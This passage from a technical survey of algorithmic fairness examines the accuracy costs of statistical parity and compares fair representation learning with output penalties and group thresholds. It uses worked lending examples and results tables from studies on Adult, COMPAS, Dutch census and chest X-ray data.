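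Suppose 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 would repay a loan, and a bank knows exactly who would repay. If it lends to the same share r of each group, with r between 30% and 60%, it turns away some people in group 1 who would repay and lends to some in group 0 who would not.

| Share of each group that gets a loan | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 0 | Overall error, equal groups | Overall error, group 1 is 80% of people |
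|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 54% | 6% | 24% | 15% | 9.6% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 6% |

The two groups' error rates always add up to 30 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, the overall error is 15% whichever lending rate the bank chooses. If group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, the bank can reduce the overall error to 6% by lending to 60% of each group. More generally, the minimum overall error is the difference in base rates multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population.

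That 6% falls entirely on the smaller group. Thirty per cent of its members get a loan they can't repay, and half of the group's loans go bad. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can look small while a minority has a high error rate. They note that at least one group's error rate must be no less than half the difference in base rates, so at least 15% here. Whether the minority is worse off depends on what a positive decision means. A loan that goes bad can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. On COMPAS, the same solution would wrongly label people in the group with the lower base rate as likely to reoffend.

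The bank may not be free to choose r either. If it can make only as many loans as there are people who would repay, it must lend to 54% of each group, and the overall error is 9.6%.

### The cost with imperfect predictions

Real classifiers make errors anyway, so the bound may require no loss of accuracy. The logistic regression on Adult from the first section misclassifies 7.1% of women and 17.4% of men. These error rates add up to 24.5 points, which is more than the 19.1-point difference in base rates.

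Enforcing parity lowers accuracy because it overrides some of the classifier's best guesses. If someone has a probability η of a positive label, reversing the best decision for that person lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2η − 1|. That is 0.1 for a person at 55% and 0.9 for a person at 95%. The most accurate way to close a gap in positive prediction rates between groups is therefore to start by reversing decisions for people close to 50%.

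This makes the first part of a gap cheap to remove. Suppose the groups are equal in size and, near 50%, each has a density c of people per unit of probability (c = 1 if people are spread evenly from 0 to 1). Raising the cut-off by t in one group and lowering it by t in the other closes 2ct of the gap and costs ct² in accuracy. Closing a gap of g therefore costs

g² / (4c).

With c = 1, closing 10 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.25 points, and closing 20 points lowers it by 1 point. In the bank example, by contrast, nobody is near 50%, so every changed decision is a full error.

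Zhao and Gordon trained a network on Adult against an adversary that took the network's last hidden layer as input, and varied the adversary's weight. Their experiment shows that accuracy can fall further when this weight is too high.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error (%) | Sum of the two groups' error rates (points) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
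| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

A weight of 5 removed more than four fifths of the parity gap and added 0.9 points of error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error but barely changed the gap, so most of the added error at the highest weight was unnecessary for parity.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how closely the label is tied to S, and Menon and Williamson express it through a measure of how well the two align. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) likewise found, on financial and criminal justice data, that parity reduces accuracy only slightly when other attributes, uncorrelated with S, can predict the label. Similar base rates across groups probably help explain why FairGNN lost so little accuracy on Pokec.

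At the other extreme, exact parity can make a classifier useless. Suppose its only input is a yes-or-no attribute that 70% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 have. If it accepts a share u of people with the attribute and a share v of people without it, the parity gap is 0.2 × |u − v|. Exact parity requires u = v, so the classifier has to ignore its only input. A 5-point gap would let u and v differ by 25 points. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for representations computed from X alone, and shows that allowing a little dependence on S can restore some usefulness. The problem comes from the inputs, so it affects both routes equally.

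### One frontier for a single task

For a single yes-or-no task, both routes can in principle reach the same accuracy at a given level of parity. Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) prove in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* that classifiers and representations have the same accuracy-parity frontier if a representation's unfairness is measured by the total variation distance between the groups' distributions.

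Both routes can reach the same accuracy at any given level of unfairness. To see why, suppose a classifier's decision is used as the representation, so that Z is 1 for people it accepts and 0 for people it rejects. The total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z then equals the classifier's parity gap, and a head that outputs Z is as accurate as the classifier. Conversely, the most accurate head on any representation has a parity gap no larger than the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z.

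In the theorem, both the classifier and the encoder can use S as an input. The same argument works if neither can, though the frontier is then usually lower. The argument doesn't apply if only one of them can use S, so comparing an encoder that uses S with a penalised classifier that doesn't would mix the effect of the method with the effect of access to S.

Kozdoba and colleagues also estimated the frontier on real data. They trained a calibrated classifier for each group to estimate each person's probability of a positive label, sorted these probabilities into bins, and calculated how best to merge people from the two groups into shared values of Z. Fair normalising flows, a trained representation method, had higher error than the estimated frontier and couldn't reach the full range of parity gaps. On Adult, COMPAS and law school data, two classification methods also did much worse than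 the estimated frontier: a boosted-tree model with a fairness constraint, and a method that set group thresholds after training.

It is surprising that the group thresholds fall short of the estimated frontier, because such thresholds are optimal when the underlying probabilities are right. Either the classifier that supplied the scores was weaker than the ones used to estimate the frontier, or the estimate is too optimistic. The solver also isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. The experiments show that trained systems can be improved on both routes, but their exact distance from the frontier is uncertain.

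### Why constraining the representation usually costs more

The representation in the proof contains only one bit, the decision itself, but encoders are built to produce a useful Z, which contains much more. An adversary or distance penalty is meant to equalise all of it across groups, including differences that would never change a decision. For a classifier with one fixed threshold, statistical parity requires only that the same share of each group score above the threshold.

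An encoder for several tasks also has to meet a stricter condition than parity on each task. Suppose two decisions each go to half of every group. In group 0 the same half gets both, while in group 1 everyone gets exactly one. Both decisions satisfy parity, but a representation that stores them both differs completely between the groups. A head that accepts people whose two decisions match would accept everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. To prevent this, the encoder's owner must give up some information that both original tasks could have used without violating parity.

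If the later tasks are unknown, the encoder may also discard information they need. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained representations with one label and tested them on others. The representations did much worse on tasks weakly related to the training label, whichever method produced them. On some tasks from a health dataset, predictions from the debiased representation even had a larger parity gap than those from an ordinary one. Removing group information from a representation can therefore reduce accuracy on a new task without achieving parity on it.

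*Provably Fair Representations* calls part of this extra loss of accuracy the cost of mistrust. It compares the accuracy achievable from a cleaned representation with the accuracy that a trusted user could reach with the original data and S during training.

Optimisation adds to the difference in accuracy between the two routes. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the adversary kept reducing accuracy after the parity gap had almost stopped falling. A single score is also much easier to equalise across groups than a representation with hundreds of dimensions.

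### The 2026 invariance study

The largest recent test of these costs is *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, from September 2026. It covers five tabular datasets (Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, US communities and crime, and Taiwanese credit) and two tasks on CheXpert chest X-rays, detecting edema and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The researchers compared three kinds of training:

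- Ordinary training has no fairness term.
- Marginal invariance is what earlier sections call invariance, and it implies parity.
- Class-conditional invariance gives Z the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label, which implies equalised odds.

The main method was fair normalising flows, invertible networks that allow the density of the representation Z to be calculated in each group. Training can then reduce the difference between these densities without an adversary. An earlier attempt used gradient reversal on the X-rays, with eight adversary strengths and five random seeds, but newly trained probes could still identify patients' sex with an AUC of about 0.95.

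The tabular experiments took 1,800 runs. For each dataset, the researchers kept the natural base rates, equalised them, or removed 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. In the 60 X-ray runs, they either kept the natural rates or removed half of the positive images of women. They then trained five types of probe, including boosted trees and neural networks, to predict S from each representation.

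The table gives results averaged over three seeds, after the researchers removed half of the positives. S is sex in all three tasks. The Dutch task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation, and its training base rates are 20% for women and 62% for men. In the X-ray test sets, the base rates are 20.5% and 30.9% for edema and 8.5% and 16.0% for cardiomegaly. Gaps are in percentage points.

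| Task and training | Task AUC | Best probe AUC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 30 | 5 | 22 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1 | 31 | 44 |
| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 27 | 3 | 23 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
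| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Cardiomegaly, marginal | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Cardiomegaly, class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.62 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap in all three tasks, but the loss in predictive performance varied widely. On the Dutch data, accuracy fell from 82% to 64%, while class-conditional invariance kept it at 81%. Marginal invariance lowered AUC by 0.07–0.19 across the five tabular datasets, but by only about 0.01 on the X-rays.

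The smaller difference in base rates explains part of this contrast. X-rays also contain a lot of information about sex that has little to do with the diagnosis, so an encoder can discard much of it with little loss of accuracy. But the X-ray representations were further from invariance, with probe AUCs of 0.62–0.64, and removing the information completely might have reduced accuracy more.

The bound explains only part of the loss in accuracy. None of the study's 2,040 evaluations fell below it, but many were far above it. On the Dutch data with natural base rates, the groups' error rates under marginal invariance summed to 70 points, while the base rates differ by only about 29.

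### Aligning the score instead

The study directly compares aligning the groups' distributions of Z with aligning their distributions of the ordinary model's score, using the Dutch data with half of women's positive examples removed.

| Dutch data | Task AUC | Parity gap (points) | Equalised-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 29.6 | 5.5 |
| Score aligned | 0.813 | 0.6 | 25.8 |
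| Representation aligned | 0.707 | 0.7 | 31.3 |

Equalising the score distributions lowered AUC by 0.083, and aligning the whole representation lowered it by a further 0.106 for the same parity gap. Aligning the scores enforces parity at every threshold, so requiring it at only one might reduce accuracy less. The comparison covers one dataset and starts from a trained model, so it is closer to post-processing than to training with an output penalty.

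An exploratory test on edema supports the same conclusion. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.840. A method that released only a score reached 0.825–0.829 and lowered probe performance on that score to about 0.51. Penalising differences in Z with MMD gave 0.80–0.82, and only one of its five settings met the researchers' criterion for near-chance probes. The test used one seed, so differences of 0.01 may be noise.

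### The conflict with equalised odds

On the Dutch data, marginal invariance raised the equalised-odds gap from 5 points to 31. The identity from *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* that links positive rates to error rates shows why a large increase was likely. Setting the difference between the groups' positive rates to zero implies that

larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap ≥ |π₁ − π₀| × (TPR − FPR),

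where TPR and FPR on the right can come from either group. If base rates are 62% and 20% and TPR − FPR is 0.5 in one group, parity forces a gap of at least 21 points in one of the two error measures. The only ways to avoid it are to bring the base rates closer or to make the classifier less informative.

By the same identity, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds, with equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, has a parity gap of exactly |π₁ − π₀| × (TPR − FPR). For edema, the base rates are 10 points apart and TPR − FPR is near 0.5, so the gap should be about 5 points, which matches the gap under class-conditional invariance. Parity and equalised odds therefore conflict on the X-rays too, but only slightly.

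This is also why marginal invariance could reduce the equalised-odds gap on the X-rays. After ordinary training, the decisions differed between groups more than the base rates did, so moving part of the way towards parity improved both criteria. At a medium strength, the equalised-odds gap fell to about 2 points for edema and 1 point for cardiomegaly. At the highest strength it rose to about 5 points on both tasks, while the parity gap fell from 7 and 5 points to about 1. Stopping before full invariance is therefore better for someone who cares about both criteria.

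A penalty on predictions leads to the same conflict. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* limited the difference in average scores on Adult, in networks also trained to resist small deliberate changes to their inputs. On unaltered data, a medium limit cut the gap in positive decisions for a small neural network from 18.3 points to 10.0 and lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative labels) from 77.5% to 74.3%. The true-positive rate went from 8.7 points higher for men to 8.7 points higher for women. The standard deviation across three seeds was about 5 points, but the average direction also reversed for logistic regression.

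The size of the conflict also depends on the threshold. At the invariance study's chosen thresholds, which balance true-positive and false-positive rates, marginal invariance gave an equalised-odds gap of 40 points on Adult, compared with 28 for ordinary training. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap was 6 points for marginal invariance and 39 for ordinary training. The smaller gap is misleading, because the invariant model made few positive predictions at 0.5, and a model that predicts the negative class for nearly everyone has similar error rates in every group.

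### The conflict with calibration

A score is calibrated within a group if, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have a positive label. To calculate the calibration gap, the study subtracts each group's average score from its base rate (the share of the group with a positive label) and compares the two results. If both groups have the same average score, this gap must equal the difference in base rates.

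The results follow that rule closely. Under marginal invariance, the calibration gap was 44 points on the Dutch data, where base rates differ by about 42, and 10 points for edema, where they differ by about 10. The Dutch model's average score was 22 points too high for women and 22 points too low for men, so a user who read the score as a probability would be badly misled about both sexes. The gap in precision between the sexes rose from 27 to 63 points.

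Class-conditional invariance also hurt calibration, but less. On the Dutch data, the ordinary model was already poorly calibrated by sex, with a gap of 22 points, and class-conditional invariance barely changed that. On edema, the gap rose from 1 point to 7. Calibration matters a great deal to a doctor who weighs a predicted risk against a treatment's side effects, but less to an organisation that uses only the final decision.

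### Changed base rates

The researchers also trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on populations where the base rates differed. The distribution of Z in group a is a mixture:

P(Z | a) = πₐ·P(Z | positive, a) + (1 − πₐ)·P(Z | negative, a).

If the base rate changes but the distribution of features within each label stays the same, only the weights in the mixture of these distributions change. Class-conditional invariance still holds, but marginal invariance usually fails because it depends on the weights.

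The test confirmed this. As the difference in base rates grew to its largest, the parity gap under marginal invariance rose from 2 points to 19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalised-odds gap fell from 5 points to 3, but the parity gap rose from 1 point to 32. At the largest difference, marginal invariance therefore gave more equal decision rates than class-conditional invariance, even though its guarantee no longer held.

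### What the study supports

The researchers conclude that invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. They advise against marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal, and see no reason to prefer it to the class-conditional version. They still suggest reducing group information to the smallest amount that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair, because every ordinary model encoded more of it than accurate prediction needed.

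Proofs give strong evidence that the criteria conflict, but the evidence for how much accuracy is lost is weaker. The largest differences in base rates came from deleting examples and may not resemble real differences. No method reached exact invariance, and the best tabular probes still had AUCs of 0.52–0.58 under marginal invariance. The main results also use the strongest fairness settings, while weaker settings gave a better balance between performance and parity.

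The advice to prefer class-conditional invariance also depends on the labels being a sound basis for comparing people. Someone who chose parity because they distrust the labels therefore has a reason to prefer marginal invariance.

### When removing group information helps performance

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ask whether fair representations can ever improve predictions. They divide the input into features caused by the condition of interest and features caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is the first kind and the surrounding skin colour is the second. They call a dataset biased if skin colour helps predict the recorded diagnosis even when the model already has the lesion's features.

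Their main theorem combines two observations:

1. Removing group information has an effect only if ordinary training would have encoded it. Ordinary training encodes it only if it helps to predict the label, so the training data must be biased.
2. Removing group information does no harm only if it is useless for predicting the label at test time, so the test data must be unbiased.

If the training and test data come from the same distribution, removing group information either changes nothing or reduces the information available about the label. This argument assumes an ideal model that encodes everything useful and nothing else. The 2026 study shows that real networks don't meet this assumption. On edema, class-conditional invariance lowered the best probe's AUC from 0.98 to 0.60, while the task AUC fell by only 0.01.

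Jones and colleagues tested the theory with 660 training runs on five medical image datasets, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When training and test data matched, adversarial debiasing left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in every combination.

They then biased one group's training data in one of three ways, by corrupting its images, removing some of its examples to change its base rate, or corrupting its labels, and tested on unaltered data. Debiasing clearly helped the affected group only when its images were corrupted and group membership was easy to identify from the images. It gave little benefit with the other two biases. When group membership was hard to identify, debiasing substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, probably because the features that reveal the group are then entangled with those that reveal the disease.

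These results support removing group information when a model has learned a shortcut that won't work once the model is deployed, but they don't show how often that happens. Jones and colleagues treated the unaltered datasets as unbiased, and they acknowledge that artificial corruption may not capture the complexity of real bias.

### Accuracy against biased labels

All these accuracy losses are relative to the recorded labels. If the labels are biased, a drop in measured accuracy may be an improvement. Jones and colleagues point out that a test set from the same source as the training set has the same bias, so maximising accuracy on it favours models that reproduce that bias.

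Suppose an employer has equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group are qualified for promotion. Managers record 40% of the qualified women as unqualified, so the recorded base rates are 50% for men and 30% for women. A classifier that reproduces the records exactly has a measured accuracy of 100% and a 20-point parity gap, but it is wrong about a fifth of the women. A classifier that classifies everyone correctly satisfies parity, yet its measured accuracy is 90%. The bound still holds for accuracy measured against the records, but this classifier's measured errors are all cases where the record is wrong.

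Parity doesn't guarantee those corrections, because a classifier could also reach it by promoting women at random. If the managers overlooked qualified women at random, the women who look most promising in the records are still the most qualified, and promoting the top half of each sex gives the right result. If they overlooked mothers in particular, a classifier trained on the records would rank mothers too low, and enforcing parity would mostly lead to promotions for other women. If men and women are actually qualified at different rates, promoting them at equal rates creates new errors. The employer can't tell which case applies from the parity gap alone, so it needs outside evidence about the labels, such as a fresh assessment of a sample of employees.

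The argument therefore weakens the accuracy objection to parity on either route, but it doesn't show that removing group information repairs biased labels. Jones and colleagues tested the models trained on corrupted labels against the original labels, so any repair should have raised measured accuracy. Adversarial debiasing still gave little benefit.

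## Does the combination beat a single method at the same accuracy?

Researchers usually test a joint objective with an ablation. They delete one term, keep the other weights fixed, and report that the parity gap grew. This shows that the deleted term helped at those weights, but not that two terms beat one, because the remaining term might have done as well with a larger weight.

Suppose two penalties do exactly the same thing. The unconstrained classifier has a parity gap of G = 20 points, reducing it to r costs (G − r)²/4 in accuracy (the formula from the previous section with c = 1), and each penalty adds its weight times r² to the loss. If the weights add up to w, training settles at

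r = G / (1 + 4w).

With both penalties weighted at 0.5, the parity gap is 4 points. Removing one penalty raises the gap to 6.7 points, but doubling the other's weight to 1 brings it back to 4 points at the same accuracy. The increase therefore doesn't show that the two penalties complement each other.

In theory, both methods have the same accuracy-parity frontier for a single task, so combining them can't beat a perfectly trained single method on accuracy and parity. Any advantage has to come from imperfect training or limited data, or appear on another measure, such as leakage of group information.

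### What a fair comparison requires

The combination and the single methods need equal tuning budgets. Setting either weight of a joint objective to zero leaves a single method, so with unlimited tuning the combination can't do worse than either method alone. But with 49 training runs, a researcher can try 49 values of one weight or only a seven-by-seven grid of two. If the budgets are unequal, the method tried with more settings also has more chances of a good result by luck, which was a problem with the FairGNN ablation. If all settings were equally good and the gap varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of FairGNN's 28 pairs of weights would look about 0.7 points better than the best of seven covariance weights.

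A fair test compares the methods across the whole trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity, since one method may be more accurate at a parity gap of 10 percentage points and less accurate at 2. It runs each setting with several random seeds, chooses settings on validation data, and reports results on separate test data.

Finally, it trains a fresh probe on Z for every method, because classifiers with equal accuracy and equal parity gaps can still differ in leakage. No published comparison of an adversary on Z with an output penalty seems to meet all these conditions. The closest large studies combine other interventions.

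### Fifty combinations on four datasets

In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested nine interventions alone and in 50 combinations on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset. Two interventions edit the training data, four change the training of a logistic regression, and three change its decisions afterwards. Each combination uses at most one of each kind. They scored the results on nine fairness measures and averaged them over three random splits.

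On average, adding interventions increased fairness and reduced accuracy, but a single intervention scored better than two in 44% of comparisons. Three interventions did no better than two, and had lower accuracy or F1 (a score that balances precision against the true-positive rate) in 75% of comparisons. The average gap in positive decisions between groups fell from 12 points with no intervention to 5 points with two. With three interventions instead of none, F1 fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged group and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged one.

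The ten methods with the smallest parity gaps were all combinations, but so were 50 of the 60 entries in the ranking, so chance alone would produce this result about 14% of the time. Three combinations had larger parity gaps than plain logistic regression, and all three included calibrated equalised odds, which changes decisions to meet a criterion other than statistical parity.

A bigger problem is that Ghai and colleagues used default settings throughout. One of their interventions, the Prejudice Remover, is an output penalty. Used alone, it ranked 52nd of 60 for parity, only four places above no intervention, probably because its default weight was too small. Adding almost any other intervention to such a weak penalty would reduce the parity gap, but increasing the penalty's weight might also reduce it.

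The Disparate Impact Remover, which edits the attributes X so that they reveal less about S, is the closest method in the study to an adversary. Pairing it with the Prejudice Remover gave a smaller parity gap than the penalty alone, but the published ranking lists only the ten best and ten worst, so it doesn't show whether the pair beat the Disparate Impact Remover alone. The study therefore gives some reason to expect a weak output penalty to improve when a constraint on the inputs is added, but little reason to expect the combination to beat a well-tuned penalty.

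### When a second correction goes too far

In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023) ran nine sequences of interventions on seven datasets with six types of model. They measured parity by dividing the disadvantaged group's rate of positive decisions by the advantaged group's, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

The result depended on how unequal the decisions were before the second intervention. Adding reject option classification helped every time the original ratio was below 0.6 and editing the data left it below 0.8. This method changes decisions near the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. When the first step brought the ratio close to 1, a second step often pushed it well past 1, which put the advantaged group at a disadvantage. Combining a fairness constraint in training with reject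 option classification helped on Adult, German Credit and US mortgage data, but badly over-corrected on the bank data and data about bank accounts in Africa.

Building a representation with the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, then setting separate thresholds for each group, comes fairly close to constraining both the representation and the predictions. Nagireddy and colleagues found that this sequence behaved unexpectedly on some datasets, and that the prototype method alone tended to over-correct models that were already fairly equal.

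Over-correction is less of a risk in a joint objective. When methods are applied in sequence, each step may make its correction regardless of how much the earlier step corrected. An output penalty in a joint objective responds to the remaining gap, and its gradient changes sign if the gap reverses. The study is therefore better evidence against applying ready-made tools in sequence than against training with two terms at once. It still suggests that a second constraint helps most when the first has left a large gap, which fits the earlier analysis of when an output penalty is redundant.

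### Two routes to the same rule

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, came closer to a comparison at equal accuracy. They studied tasks with several possible labels and derived the most accurate classifier under a limit on disparity. For parity, it picks the label i with the largest value of

ηᵢ(x) + Σₐ λᵢ,ₐ·(1 − pₐ(x)/ωₐ),

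where ηᵢ(x) is the probability of label i, pₐ(x) is the probability that the person belongs to group a, ωₐ is that group's share of the population, and the numbers λ set the size of the correction. This extends Menon and Williamson's individual cut-offs to more than two labels.

Their first method learns this rule during training, by assigning different penalties to different errors and adjusting them until the disparity is within the limit. Their second trains a model for accuracy, estimates each person's group with an auxiliary model, and then solves for λ. To combine the two, they trained with the first method until the disparity fell below a set level (10 or 5 points for parity) and then applied the second. On Brazilian exam data and US income data, the combination usually performed better than one method and worse than the other, though it occasionally did slightly better than both.

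We would expect this result from two methods that target the same rule. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead explain it by saying that the training method corrects bias in the representation and the later step corrects the output, but their training loss has no term that acts on Z. An adversary on Z has a different target, equal distributions for every possible head, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from adding one. The result is evidence against the assumption that correcting a model at two stages is better than correcting it well at one.

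### FairEnc's complementary terms

Some ablations look more favourable to combining methods. In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) trained a model to detect glaucoma from eye scans and clinical notes, and called its three fairness terms "essential and complementary". One term trains the text encoder to produce similar representations for versions of a note that mention different demographic details. Another reduces the mutual information between the image representation and S. The third is an adversary that takes the image representation as input.

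All three terms act on representations rather than predictions. The ablation can therefore show whether several ways of removing group information from Z work better than one, but not whether an output penalty complements an adversary. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three seeds, with the parity gap averaged over race, gender, ethnicity and language.

| Terms included | Parity gap (points) | AUC (%) |
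|---|---|---|
| Text | 9.9 ± 5.5 | 70.7 ± 2.7 |
| Mutual information | 9.4 ± 1.7 | 73.1 ± 2.1 |
| Adversary | 8.6 ± 5.3 | 70.3 ± 7.1 |
| Text and mutual information | 6.4 ± 2.0 | 73.9 ± 0.6 |
| Text and adversary | 7.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mutual information and adversary | 7.8 ± 1.9 | 72.9 ± 0.9 |
| All three | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |

The averages improve with each added term, but the differences are small compared with the noise. The full method's gap is 1.3 points smaller than the gap without the adversary, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

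A second experiment further weakens the evidence from the ablation. Elhabebe and colleagues kept all three terms and changed one weight at a time, multiplying or dividing it by 2 or 10. The gap rose to between 6.9 and 10.7 points in all twelve cases. Removing the adversary gave a gap of 6.4 points, smaller than the gap from halving its weight (9.1 points) or doubling it (9.2). If the adversary helped consistently, halving its weight should give a gap between those with the full weight and with no adversary.

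The more likely explanation is that the results are noisy and only the full method had its weights tuned. A grid search chose those weights, and the reduced versions reused them. To show that the terms complement each other, the researchers would have to tune the method in each row of the table separately, with the same number of runs.

Dai and Wang retuned the reduced versions of FairGNN, so their ablation is still the best direct evidence for pairing an adversary with an output penalty, although the search was unequal.

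### Accuracy first, thresholds afterwards

A serious alternative to all of these methods is to train the most accurate model available, with neither constraint, and then set a separate threshold for each group. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared this approach with methods that edit the data or change the training. They used 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, with equalised odds as the fairness criterion.

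They argue that earlier comparisons put group thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers required exact equality from thresholds but allowed other methods some disparity, and they compared methods built on models of different quality. Suppose a fairness method is 80% accurate with a disparity of 2 points, while an ordinary model is 82% accurate but falls to 79% when group thresholds reduce its disparity to 2 points. If the fairness method's scores would give 83% accuracy without the fairness limit, it started from better scores than the ordinary model, and its one-point lead may have nothing to do with how it achieves fairness.

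To separate the two, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", which chooses group thresholds for accuracy alone and so removes the fairness limit from a finished model. On each of five US census datasets, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models, with 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method (including no fairness method).
2. Unprocess every model and find the one with the highest accuracy on validation data.
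3. Set new group thresholds on that one model's scores for each permitted level of disparity.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The thresholded model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. This was also true on medical expenditure data and in a repeat of the test with only two racial groups. Thresholds also took little compute, while one of the strongest training methods took about ten times as long to fit as the ordinary model it was based on.

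Part of this result is guaranteed, because group thresholds on a model's scores can reproduce the model's own decisions, so they can't do worse than the model on the data used to set them. Surprisingly, one model chosen without regard to fairness was enough at every level.

On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method rather than an ordinary model. On two of those three, the method removes linear correlation with S from the inputs. Removing group information and then setting thresholds by group was therefore the best sequence on two datasets, though the model may have been chosen for only a small advantage in accuracy.

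Cruz and Hardt's experiments included neither an adversary nor a joint objective, so they don't test the combination directly. They included the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, which reached low disparity only with a large loss of accuracy. The change of criterion is a limited concern, because the most accurate rule for parity also applies group thresholds to the true probabilities. Thresholds should therefore be hard to beat whenever a model estimates those probabilities well, as boosted trees often do on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt left out images and text, but Lohaus and colleagues also found that group thresholds did better than an output penalty on the CelebA images.

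### Evidence since 2023

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, asked whether accuracy and fairness need to be trained together at all. They first fit a model f for accuracy, then train a correction g to minimise

L(f + g, f) + λ·L_fair(f + g).

The first term keeps the corrected predictions close to the original ones. The second is the fairness term, an adversary that takes the predictions as input. Neither term uses the true labels.

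For linear regression, they prove that this gives exactly the same model as joint training. The reason is geometric. The errors y − f of a least-squares fit are at right angles to every linear prediction, so for any linear model h,

‖y − h‖² = ‖y − f‖² + ‖f − h‖².

The first term on the right is fixed, so staying close to the labels is equivalent to staying close to f. For other models the two can differ, but on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit the correction reached a trade-off similar to joint adversarial training's. This weakens the case for including an output constraint in the main training run. It doesn't affect the case for an adversary that takes Z as input, because the correction doesn't change Z.

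Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, provide the best evidence that thresholds on an ordinary model can be improved. They train the representation to suit the thresholds applied afterwards. For each group, the method finds the threshold that gives exact parity, then moves the scores between the ordinary threshold and the parity threshold towards the parity threshold. Relaxing the parity limit slightly then recovers more accuracy.

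They compared whole frontiers between accuracy and statistical parity over five runs. Their main measure is hypervolume, the area of the accuracy-parity plane containing every point that at least one of a method's results matches or beats on both accuracy and parity. A larger hypervolume is better.

| Dataset | Group thresholds alone | Thresholds with a trained representation | Best of three in-training methods |
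|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

On the two sets of face photographs, training the representation clearly improved on thresholds alone. On Adult and COMPAS, the improvement was less than two standard errors. This fits Cruz and Hardt's conclusion that thresholds leave little room for improvement on tabular data. The in-training methods had the largest hypervolume on two datasets, but they produced some poor trade-offs. On a second measure that counts those against a method, thresholds alone matched or beat all three in-training methods on every dataset.

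Sakata and Fukuchi therefore show that adjusting both the representation and the output can work better than adjusting either alone, at least for images. But they train a separate transformation for each group and don't try to hide S, so their result supports shaping Z for the task, not removing group information from it.

Thresholds can also fail when used carelessly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to eight evaluations, including lending, health care and education. The tool reduced the parity gap in nine of the 14 cases where the gap began above 20 points, and increased it in three of the four where the gap began below 5. Each of the five failures with large gaps was reversed either by excluding very small groups or by fitting the thresholds on held-out data instead of the training data. A flexible model is usually overconfident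 about its training examples, so thresholds that equalise the groups on those examples may not do so for new people.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on privacy-protected synthetic data and found that methods that adjust a trained model's decisions were the most reliable overall. Calibrated equalised odds was again the exception, as its results varied widely.

### What thresholds need and what they leave undone

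Group thresholds require S for every person when a decision is made. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists twelve methods that adjust a model after training. Nine of them also require S for each decision, and only one of the other three works with any type of model.

A method can use an estimate of S instead of S itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues get theirs from an auxiliary model, and Eberhard and colleagues' correction uses only X. But using an estimate brings back two problems of penalised networks, unfairness within groups and doubts about legality. Thresholds at least make the different treatment visible, so a regulator or court can examine it.

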